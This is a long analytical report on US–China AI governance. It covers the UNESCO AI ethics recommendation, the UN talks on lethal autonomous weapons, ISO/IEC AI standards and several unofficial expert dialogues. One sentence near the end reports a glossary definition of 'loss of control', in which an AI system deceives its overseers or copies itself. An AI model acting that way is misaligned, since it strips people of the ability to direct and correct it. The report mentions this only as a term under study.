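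UNESCO promised two tools for putting the principles into practice. The first is a readiness assessment of whether a country's laws, institutions, infrastructure and skills are sufficient to apply the recommendation. The second is an ethical impact assessment of particular AI systems. Under the recommendation, governments should set up a procedure, especially for public authorities, to predict how a system will affect people's rights, workers and the environment, and to decide how to limit any harm. Outside reviewers should be able to examine the algorithms, data and design, and officials should publish the assessment where appropriate and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

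A Chinese city that followed this procedure before installing face-recognition cameras would have to ask whether the purpose was legitimate, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the result would be mass surveillance. Chinese practice was far from this. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that the guidelines encouraged "quite the opposite" of what China had been doing. It cited a ranking by the British research firm Comparitech that put 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities in China. The ranking counts cameras, so it does not show how much of the footage AI systems analyse. But in 2019 the United States had blacklisted companies that supplied this kind of analysis, and the alleged abuses in Xinjiang are hard to reconcile with any reading of the sentence on mass surveillance.

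Social scoring is a less clear-cut case because China's social credit system consists mostly of blacklists and compliance records kept by courts and regulators, and it does not give every citizen a single national score. UNESCO defined neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance", so Beijing could maintain that it did neither. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that several member states were known to use AI for such surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, named no country.

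### The American absence

The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, eleven months before the organization commissioned the recommendation. It sent observers to the negotiations in 2021 but had no part in the decision. The recommendation is therefore good evidence that China was willing to accept international language on AI ethics, but not that the two countries reached an agreement.

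The United States was absent from UNESCO for reasons other than its rivalry with China. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal in 2017, citing unpaid dues, the need for reform and what it called anti-Israel bias. Rivalry played a larger part in the return. American officials explained in 2023 that China had gained influence over UNESCO's standards, including those on AI, while the United States was away. The country rejoined that July, according to Particle News' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*. It then became one of the states the recommendation addresses, though it had never voted for the text.

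On 22 July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again, with effect from 31 December 2026. This will be the third US withdrawal, after a first in the 1980s. TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* (2025) attributes the decision to UNESCO's admission of Palestine and conflicts with the "America First" foreign policy. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reports that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, deeply regretted the decision. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) argues that the country will lose its part in future conversations on education, culture and science. From January 2027 the United States will again be outside UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which binds China in principle as a member.

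### Whether either text changed anything

Neither text came with much checking of compliance. For the G20, the OECD surveyed national policies in *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), with a disclaimer that the survey did not necessarily represent the official views of members. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *OECD Report Examines Implementation of AI Principles* calls it the first attempt to assess how G20 countries were applying the principles. But the survey offered only "illustrative actions", or examples of good behaviour, so the only consequence for a country that ignored a principle would be a gap in the survey.

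The OECD also collects national AI policies in an online database. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* shows that China was in the database by August 2022, a modest form of transparency that Beijing had no duty to provide. The OECD's first report on the state of implementation examined the five recommendations to governments, which the G20 had only taken note of. No G20 body was responsible for checking whether AI systems in China or the United States met the safety principle.

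UNESCO's arrangements are also voluntary, though they look stronger on paper. Member states should monitor their AI policies "credibly and transparently", and UNESCO offers methods, training and a place to publish the results. During the drafting, delegates limited the readiness assessment to "interested Member States", so governments can decline it. When Russia complained that the section on monitoring was still too long, UNESCO's secretariat assured it that the purpose was to help countries put the text into practice.

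Neither government is known to have cancelled a system, changed a law or shared safety information because of one of these texts. China issued its own AI ethics guidelines in the autumn of 2021, but that was more than a month before UNESCO's vote. The United States responded to Chinese surveillance technology mainly through the Entity List. It had no comparable tool under the G20 principles, which included no procedure for complaints.

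There is strong evidence that China's commitments did little to constrain it. China supported respect for human rights in 2019 and opposed mass surveillance in 2021, but faced no visible consequences for acting otherwise. It is also fair to say that China used the commitments to gain influence, since *Shaping AI's Future?* argues that it wants to move from taking international norms to shaping them. This is a less serious criticism, because wanting influence over rules is an ordinary reason to negotiate them. American officials wanted the same thing. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a conference in July 2021, "We can't let China write the rules around AI."

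Defenders of such texts usually say that they give rivals a shared vocabulary and a precedent. Sun and Liu count the G20 and UN discussions as groundwork for direct talks. They also want both countries to help revise the UNESCO recommendation, which the United States could do only as a UNESCO member. They point to common ground on safety, privacy, bias and risk assessment, most of which is in the 2019 principles.

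Both governments committed to "human-centered" AI at Tsukuba, but they did not settle what the term meant. In a 2024 article, nearly five years later, Sun and Liu listed a "people-centered" approach as a point on which China differs from the United States, which in their view asks only that humans stay involved in decisions. This suggests that the G20 text saved later negotiators little work. The term may still have been useful, since diplomats often agree on a phrase first and argue about its meaning later, and similar language returned in the UN resolutions of 2024.

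The evidence for a precedent is firmer. When Xi asked for a meeting on AI in 2020, he could cite principles that the United States had already accepted. The preamble of UNESCO's draft also listed them among existing frameworks. Delegates later shortened the preamble and moved the list to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran wanted the list deleted altogether, arguing that states had never reached a consensus on what the listed documents contained.

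## Where did American and Chinese officials still negotiate about AI?

American and Chinese officials negotiated about military AI year after year in a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that meets in Geneva. From 2018, engineers and standards officials from the two countries also worked together on technical standards for civilian AI. Work in both areas continued through the trade war, the chip controls and Beijing's suspension of military talks in August 2022. The two countries' officials had little to argue over in the G20 text, and only China had a vote on UNESCO's.

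### Eleven principles and the consensus rule

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. The treaty's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, at an informal meeting attended by 87 states, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). They set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017. Although called experts, the group's members are government delegations that speak for their states, so the group is an official, multilateral channel.

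Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons take decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether delegates accept a proposal and adopts it without a vote if nobody objects. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, shows how much power this gives a single delegation. Russia let the rules of procedure pass only on the understanding that campaign groups would make no accusations against states, and warned that the decision would otherwise be void. The chair took note, saw no objection and moved on.

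Under this rule, a text passes only if neither Washington nor Beijing blocks it. In August 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. The convention's members endorsed them that November, about five weeks after Washington blacklisted several Chinese AI companies.

The principles are based on international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight, and affirm that it applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, review the legality of new ones, and protect them against hacking and theft by terrorists. States should also assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment. Under one principle, governments should not talk about the technology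 as if it were human. Others reassure the military powers and the technology industry that new rules should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy and that the convention is meant to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

The principles do not ban any weapon or settle how much human control is enough. The United States conceded very little by accepting them, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But they cover military AI, which the G20 had left out. They also address risk assessment and protection against hacking, which a US–China military dialogue would probably have taken up early.

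### What China offered to ban

The group had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon in its early years. A United Nations summary of the April 2018 session mentions four broad approaches to describing one. The choice mattered because a government could support a ban but define the banned weapons in a way that exempted its own.

On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so China could still develop and build such weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots nevertheless listed China among 26 states that backed a ban. China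 was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

China had submitted its definition a few days earlier. It described autonomous weapons as lethal, outside human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept these five traits and allowed for states to negotiate a ban on weapons that have all of them. A highly autonomous weapon would be "acceptable" if humans could suspend it at any time and it complied with humanitarian law.

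Suppose an army sends a drone with an explosive warhead to patrol a hundred square kilometres for two hours. The operator loads a profile of an enemy armoured vehicle and leaves the drone to search. When its software finds a match, the drone dives onto the vehicle without human approval. The operator can recall the drone by radio until it dives, and the software does not change during the flight.

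| Trait in China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, because the operator can recall it |
| No way to stop it once it has started | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it searches for armoured vehicles |
| Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No |

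China's proposed ban would not cover this drone, although no human approves the strike. The Pentagon's 2012 directive would classify the drone as an autonomous weapon, because once activated it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. The expert group's later draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would also cover the drone, even though the operator chose the type of target. So would the Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary, whose entry on AI weapons, quoted by Kania, describes them as automatically pursuing, distinguishing and destroying enemy targets.

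China was offering to give up almost nothing, because hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not stop and that killed at random, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Kania suggests that Beijing may have hoped to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments have to worry more about public opinion. She also doubts that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders value central control and are reluctant to give even their own subordinates much freedom.

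In its 2022 paper, China defended the narrow approach by arguing that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence, and that a wider discussion would bring in more disagreements and make any result less likely. The second argument is somewhat persuasive because one objection is enough to stop a text in this group.

The United States was more open about its opposition. It rejected a ban, as did Russia, Israel, France and Britain. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists an American paper on the "humanitarian benefits" of these technologies among its documents for 2018, alongside China's position paper. American officials argued that autonomy could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians, and that existing law was adequate. In practice the two positions were closer than the speeches suggested, since neither government would give up a weapon like the patrol drone.

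### The failed mandate and China's proposal of 2021

By 2021 many members wanted to move from discussing autonomous weapons to negotiating a protocol on them. The decision fell to the convention's Sixth Review Conference that December, where members would set the programme for the next five years. Shortly before it opened, an American delegate, Josh Dorosin, rejected binding rules and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Russia and India also opposed a treaty. The conference ended on 17 December without a mandate to negotiate and gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022.

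US–China rivalry contributed to this failure, though it is hard to call it the only cause, since Washington and Moscow were on the same side. Kania observes that the major militaries were reluctant to limit a technology while their potential adversaries sought an advantage in it, and by 2021 China was the adversary that most worried the Pentagon.

On the opening day, China submitted a position paper on the military use of AI in general. According to Xinhua (2021), Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it the country's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. In it, China urged countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also warned of miscalculation and escalation, and called for humans to be able to interrupt a weapon at any time. The state newspaper China Daily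 put the appeal for global strategic stability directly under the headline of Zhao's (2021) report, *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*.

Beijing thus wrote about accidents and escalation for more than 120 governments, although Gregory Allen says it had refused to hold a dialogue on them with the Pentagon. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, argues that China wanted to present itself as a responsible international player. That was probably part of its motive, but China's paper also gave American diplomats an obvious subject to follow up, and nobody has documented a bilateral discussion of it.

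The UN talks continued after the break of August 2022. The working paper with the five traits is dated 9 August, four days after the break, and China submitted a further paper, on the ethical governance of AI, on 16 November (Wang, 2022, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*). Beijing had little reason to leave the UN group over Taiwan, because leaving would have reduced its influence with dozens of other governments and would hardly have hurt the United States.

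### From principles to a draft instrument

In November 2023 the members gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that they call for armies to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on the targets, duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The agreed definition resembles the Pentagon's much more than China's. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, except where the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and time.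 The patrol drone would count because its operator has chosen neither the target nor the time.

China accepted this definition eight years after proposing a far narrower one, a real change in its position. In the following week's debate, recorded in another United Nations transcript, the American delegate singled out the definition as an advance that had "long eluded us", and China welcomed the report in a few sentences. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several missing elements, including limits on weapons that modify their own mission parameters, the provision closest to the self-learning machines that China had warned about since 2018.

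The Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. The Peruvian diplomat who was to lead the discussion had drafted a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States preferred a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

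The conference ended before dawn on 21 November 2026. Members agreed that the group should "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft at about two in the morning still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames both powers in his headline. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the American delegates had been looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

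Even so, the result goes further than any earlier mandate, because the group will now write the instrument instead of listing what it might contain. The group next meets on 1 March 2027, and any government can still block the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

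China's position remains unclear. In October 2026 it abstained when 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to urge negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against. Three weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Abstaining is compatible with being willing to accept a protocol, and since 2018 Beijing has generally kept a treaty possible without pushing hard for it. American officials said during the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that week.

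### The committee that writes AI standards

Civilian AI had its own forum, a joint committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in late 2017. The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes technical standards, which set out common terms and methods for companies and public bodies. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

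The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, holds the secretariat of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, so it organizes the meetings and circulates the drafts. China hosted the committee's first plenary in Beijing in April 2018, the same week the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time.

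Unlike the UN group, the committee can overrule a dissenting country. Each national member has one vote, and a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A government agency represents China, whereas most of the American experts come from companies, with some officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee is therefore only partly an official channel, and few of the people on it could have spoken for their governments on security.

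Experts from both countries took part in the committee that produced ISO/IEC 23894, a standard that adapts a general risk management method to AI. An organization first decides what it needs to protect, such as people's safety or privacy, and looks for sources of danger, such as poor training data or too much automation. It then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, chooses what to do about it, and repeats the process as the system changes. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for managing AI that an outside auditor can check. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a careless organization could follow the steps and still accept a bad outcome.

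These standards have influenced the two countries more visibly than the G20 principles or the UNESCO recommendation have. In its January 2023 framework for managing AI risk, NIST based its definition of an AI system partly on the committee's terminology. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024.

Rivalry nearly crowded out this cooperation. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies worried that sharing technical details with Huawei's engineers at a standards meeting might count as an unlicensed export, and some held back. The department made an exception for standards work with Huawei in June 2020. In September 2022, a month before the chip controls, it extended the exception to other companies on the list. American officials feared that if their own companies stayed away, Chinese ones would have more say over the standards,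 so competition with China was also a reason to keep cooperating.

### What neither forum could replace

Serving American and Chinese officials negotiated texts on autonomous weapons in the UN group throughout the period and agreed on one in 2019, so the claim that no shared official channel on AI remained is false. But neither the UN group nor the standards committee covered the danger that worried Gregory Allen most, a false alarm from a Chinese early-warning system. The UN group dealt with conventional weapons that choose their own targets, and the committee dealt with civilian products and organizations. The committee's field included general-purpose AI, but none of its standards before 2023 addressed severe harm from the most capable systems.

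Both were also slow. The UN group meets for about ten days a year, and the elements of 2026 came twelve years after the first informal meeting in 2014. In 2025 the convention's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, because delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. ISO and IEC published the risk-management standard in February 2023, nearly five years after the Beijing plenary and two months after the release of ChatGPT. A bilateral working group could have been as slow, but two governments that want a result can meet when they choose.

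It is harder to judge how candidly the two sides spoke. Delegates in Geneva speak in front of more than a hundred governments, and often campaigners and cameras too, so no army is likely to describe there how its weapons failed in tests. Both countries have still suggested sharing experience. In its 2022 paper, China supported case studies and scenario workshops on reducing risks, and in September 2026 the American delegate proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. The two armies would have learned more from each other in private exchanges, but Chinese diplomats in Geneva could not commit the army to take part. Engineers on the standards committee could discuss faults more freely, within the limits of trade secrets and export rules.

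Neither forum could help in a crisis, because neither had a hotline or required participants to report accidents. The UN expert group had just finished its last session of 2022 when China held large military exercises around Taiwan that August, and it did not meet again until March 2023.

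## What did the unofficial dialogues achieve?

From October 2019, American and Chinese experts met privately to discuss many of the weapons that their diplomats were debating in Geneva. They could speak more freely than the diplomats but had no authority. Their meetings continued through the pandemic and after the break of August 2022.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best documented of these contacts is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Xiao and Zhu, who both work at CISS, write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024) that the center had been studying AI and national security since 2018. Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, started the joint project in 2019. It was privately funded by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles,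 and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. The project therefore avoided the funding loss that hit the unofficial nuclear talks, which lost their Pentagon money the same year.

The two teams first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019, about two weeks after the United States blacklisted Chinese AI companies. They worked in groups on separate issues and exchanged their results before meeting again in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the city's annual security conference. Some of the Chinese scholars took part by video. The teams held their third session online that October because of the pandemic. According to CISS, Tsinghua professor Li Bin led the Chinese team at that session.

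Fu and Allen agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential, and did so until December 2020, but the meetings were not secret. The Chinese centre, CISS, announced the Munich session a day later in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020), which named both leaders. The American hosts later explained in the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

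Both institutions call the dialogue Track II, but Xiao and Zhu write that the institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. They also write that the teams kept meeting twice a year even when relations were at their worst, choosing third countries when they could meet in person. This fits the timing of the ninth meeting, which took place in February 2024, a little over four years after the first. At that pace, the teams had probably met six or seven times by the end of 2022.

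### Four subjects

John Allen's account lists four subjects, one of which was off-limits targets. The teams asked whether AI-enabled weapons needed new restrictions on what they could attack, and whether there should be areas where nobody used them. Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* gives nuclear power plants and large dams as examples.

A 1977 treaty on the laws of war already restricts attacks on both. China has joined it but the United States has not, so their treaty obligations differ even on this modest subject.

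The teams also discussed how human oversight and limits on how much force an AI-enabled weapon may use could keep a conflict from escalating by accident. They considered what part the two countries should play in building international norms as well.

The least familiar subject was off-limits data. The teams asked whether governments should limit the data they use to train weapons, and whether they should promise not to corrupt each other's training data. A targeting system learns from labelled examples, so an enemy who tampers with them may be able to make it mistake a hospital for a barracks. Armies have long tried to deceive enemy sensors, and it would be very hard to check whether a rival was keeping such a promise. But tricking a weapon into attacking civilians harms people who belong to neither army, which gives both governments some reason to rule out this kind of deception.

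Hardly any AI-enabled weapons had been used in ways the experts could study, so the teams invented scenarios. According to Xiao and Zhu, these covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and eventually large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

### Where Fu's and Allen's essays differ

Fu and Allen broke their silence on 17 December 2020 with a pair of essays in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Allen reported that both teams had affirmed three points:

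- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).
- The weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- The two sides should hold further dialogues on the risks.

None of this went beyond what the two governments had already accepted. The first two points largely overlapped with the UN's eleven principles of 2019. The experts' shared worries were more informative. Both teams thought that machine-learning systems fail in ways people do not expect or understand, that the systems' speed could escalate a conflict, and that armed groups might get hold of them. Both wanted more testing and more research into AI that can explain its results.

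Allen and Fu wrote separate essays, which differ on the law. Allen refers to distinction and proportionality in the conduct of war, where proportionality means that a particular strike must not harm too many civilians. Fu also draws on the UN Charter, under which states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and argues that the force must match the seriousness of the attack. This second meaning of proportionality concerns whether the scale of a war is justified. Two delegations could easily agree that AI weapons must be "proportionate" and have different rules in mind.

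Fu also proposed firmer restrictions. She wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, this would have ruled out every system then in existence. She also wanted rules on how armies collect and label training data, including a minimum amount of it. Allen was more cautious about remedies and more openly worried about delay. He argued that governments would find it harder to give up AI weapons once they had built them into their military plans, and that the two countries had missed the chance to act early on cyber weapons. Fu thought the militarization of AI "all but inevitable", while Allen insisted that a runaway arms race could be avoided. These views are compatible, since armies can adopt a technology without racing each other.

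Allen and Fu differ most clearly in how they treat the governments. Allen stressed that the points of agreement were the experts' views and not necessarily those of the two states, and he blamed neither government in particular for the lack of official dialogue. Fu cited Xi's proposal at the G20 and the foreign minister's initiative on data security, and wrote that "China is ready to work with the U.S." on governing AI. Although she had left the foreign ministry, this reads much like a statement on its behalf.

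### The five levels of autonomy

Fu's essay also contains the most concrete idea from the early meetings, which Allen does not mention. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons as semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated or fully automated. Most of the names resemble those used for self-driving cars. This would let governments set different rules for different levels, such as more testing or closer supervision as autonomy increases, instead of arguing over a single line between permitted and banned weapons.

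Fu did not say where one level ends and the next begins. A single grade for a whole weapon can also hide the function that matters. A drone may fly itself but need a person's approval to fire, while a stationary gun turret may fire by itself. A grade based mainly on navigation would rank the drone as more autonomous, even though the turret is more worrying. A useful scale would probably have to grade each function separately. In 2024, more than three years after Fu published the idea, Xiao and Zhu still listed a framework for levels of autonomy as something to explore.

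### A glossary with two sets of definitions

The teams found that they often used the same words for different things, and they set up a working group on terminology. Xiao and Zhu report that it reached "consensus on 25 terms", although the two sides still disagreed about the difference between autonomy and intelligence. By contrast, the Brookings Institution says that when the teams discussed the first six terms at the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies rather than looking for shared ones.

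The consensus was most likely about which terms to define. Each team published its own glossary, the Americans in the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and the Chinese in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The two glossaries cover largely the same terms but define them differently.

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
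|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Quotes the Pentagon's definition | Quotes China's 2022 paper for the UN group |
| Intelligent weapon | Gives only a technical definition of intelligence in unmanned systems | A weapon whose AI, sensors and automation give it some ability to make decisions and to find, track and attack targets |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | "Not an official military term"; the scholars take it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, including the strike |
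| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to the people who deal with it | People can understand how a system works, but transparency must not harm national interests |

The entries on human control are the most revealing because they show that the Chinese scholars were stricter on this point than their government's proposal at the UN. The patrol drone, which strikes without human approval, could pass the American test if its operator understood the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough when launching it. It would fail the Chinese scholars' test because nobody confirms the strike, yet China's official definition of the weapons it would ban excludes this drone. American diplomats could not have learned of this difference from China's UN paper alone.

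It is hard to know how much weight to give such an entry. The Chinese scholars present it as their own understanding of an academic idea, and the Americans write that none of their definitions is "official or authoritative". The glossaries can help negotiators notice when they are using the same term differently, but the definitions don't bind either government.

The dialogue covered frontier AI risk only much later. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk at their twelfth round, in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them. The American list now includes "loss of control", meaning that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. None of the four subjects of 2019 and 2020 was similar. For the period before 2023, the dialogue is good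 evidence that some experts in both countries wanted talks on military AI, but it provides little evidence about demand for talks on the most capable general-purpose systems.

### Kissinger and Schmidt in Beijing

On 21 November 2019, a month after the first Brookings–Tsinghua session, Fu discussed AI on stage at the New Economy Forum in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Kissinger had asked to join the discussion.

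By Fu's account, Kissinger asked whether the two countries were entering a truly adversarial relationship, and warned that if they drifted apart they would compete across the whole world. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025), Fu recalls the event as a roundtable on AI safety, and says she replied that the machines were more likely to "gain the upper hand" if countries used advanced AI against each other. Later debates may have influenced her memory. In her notes from the time, she began by saying that superintelligent AI was still far away.

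Schmidt and Fu met again at the Munich Security Conference on 15 February 2020, the day after the second session of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. CISS's *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020) reports that Schmidt's commission organized their public conversation and that John Allen commented on it. The two men talked mainly about jobs, privacy and values. These conversations produced no agreement, but they show that the head of the American commission was willing to appear in public with a former Chinese vice minister while his staff were studying how to stay ahead of China.

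### A code of conduct and testing standards

Another series of meetings covered military AI in more practical detail. Two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts produced the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The experts included academics and former officials who had worked in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence and weapons design. The organizers wanted them to set aside their countries' public positions and look for common limits before AI weapons became too widespread to restrict.

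DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* gives a rare account of apparently the same series. AI first came up around 2018. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, joined around 2020, when the experts were working on definitions and a voluntary code for autonomous weapons. He said the two sides had been "talking past each other" until both put their definitions in writing. When the Americans said "system", for instance, the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

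A former senior American official, speaking anonymously, described a role-playing exercise between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, a weapon from one country hits an aircraft from the other and kills the pilot. The first country's government says an algorithm failed and that it never meant to attack. The players soon saw that nobody would believe this in a tense moment unless the government had already done a great deal to show how it tested its weapons. The official thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

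The group then moved on to testing and accident investigation. Neither country would let the other investigate its military, so the experts tried to write standards for how each should investigate its own accidents. After a fatal accident or the loss of a tank or ship, a country would have to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. In December 2024 experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a list of 22 practices. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarized the list in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), and INHR, a non-profit group, published the full text.

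Under these practices, armies should test AI in conditions close to those of real operations, keep testing it after deployment, and identify catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control. That would cover the false alarm that worried Gregory Allen. The practices are voluntary, and no government is known to have adopted the list. The experts took nearly two years to agree on them, so they came after ChatGPT, but the experts could build on the definitions and the code they had worked out earlier.

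### Talks on the digital economy

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, ran a dialogue on civilian technology among executives, scholars and former officials. The dialogue's second meeting, in Sanya, China, in December 2019, covered AI as one of several subjects. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Memorandum* (2019) recommended that the two countries jointly discuss the "safety, security and ethics" of AI, and that officials working on AI, 5G networks and data have direct contact and regular meetings.

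This proposal for the missing channel came a year before Fu's. The Chinese participants included Hao Yeli, a retired general, and a vice president of Hikvision, a surveillance company that Washington had blacklisted two months earlier. Neither government is known to have taken up the idea.

The mood was much worse at the fourth meeting, held online in November 2021. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2022) records that the participants called the existing official contacts "a dead end". They again asked for cabinet-level talks, but this time about semiconductors, cloud services, data flows and the definition of national security. Their recommendations no longer included AI safety. The Chinese side complained about American export controls, and the American side complained about Chinese subsidies and market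 barriers.

Something like crowding out may have happened here. As the economic dispute grew, a group that had once asked for talks on AI safety spent a meeting discussing the dispute. But the organizers had chosen chips and business software as the meeting's subjects, and several participants came from the chip industry, so the group might well have put chips first even if the two governments had been on better terms.

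Other short contacts included roundtables on AI and US–China relations that the Atlantic Council held in Beijing and Shanghai in January 2020.

### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Large American technology firms founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and campaign groups. The search company Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018. In its announcement, the Partnership on AI (2018) said that Baidu saw a need for research and measures to keep AI safe and controllable.

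Baidu left within two years. Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021 (quoted in Slashdot, 2020). Baidu said it was still discussing a renewal. No other Chinese company had joined, so its departure left the partnership without a Chinese member.

The financial explanation is not very convincing. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated from the partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million that each of its 23 corporate members paid a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so paying for the entire partnership would have cost it about 0.05% of its revenue. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who took part in the National Committee's dialogue, told Wired that "the whole issue of China and AI became a hot potato" after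 Baidu joined.

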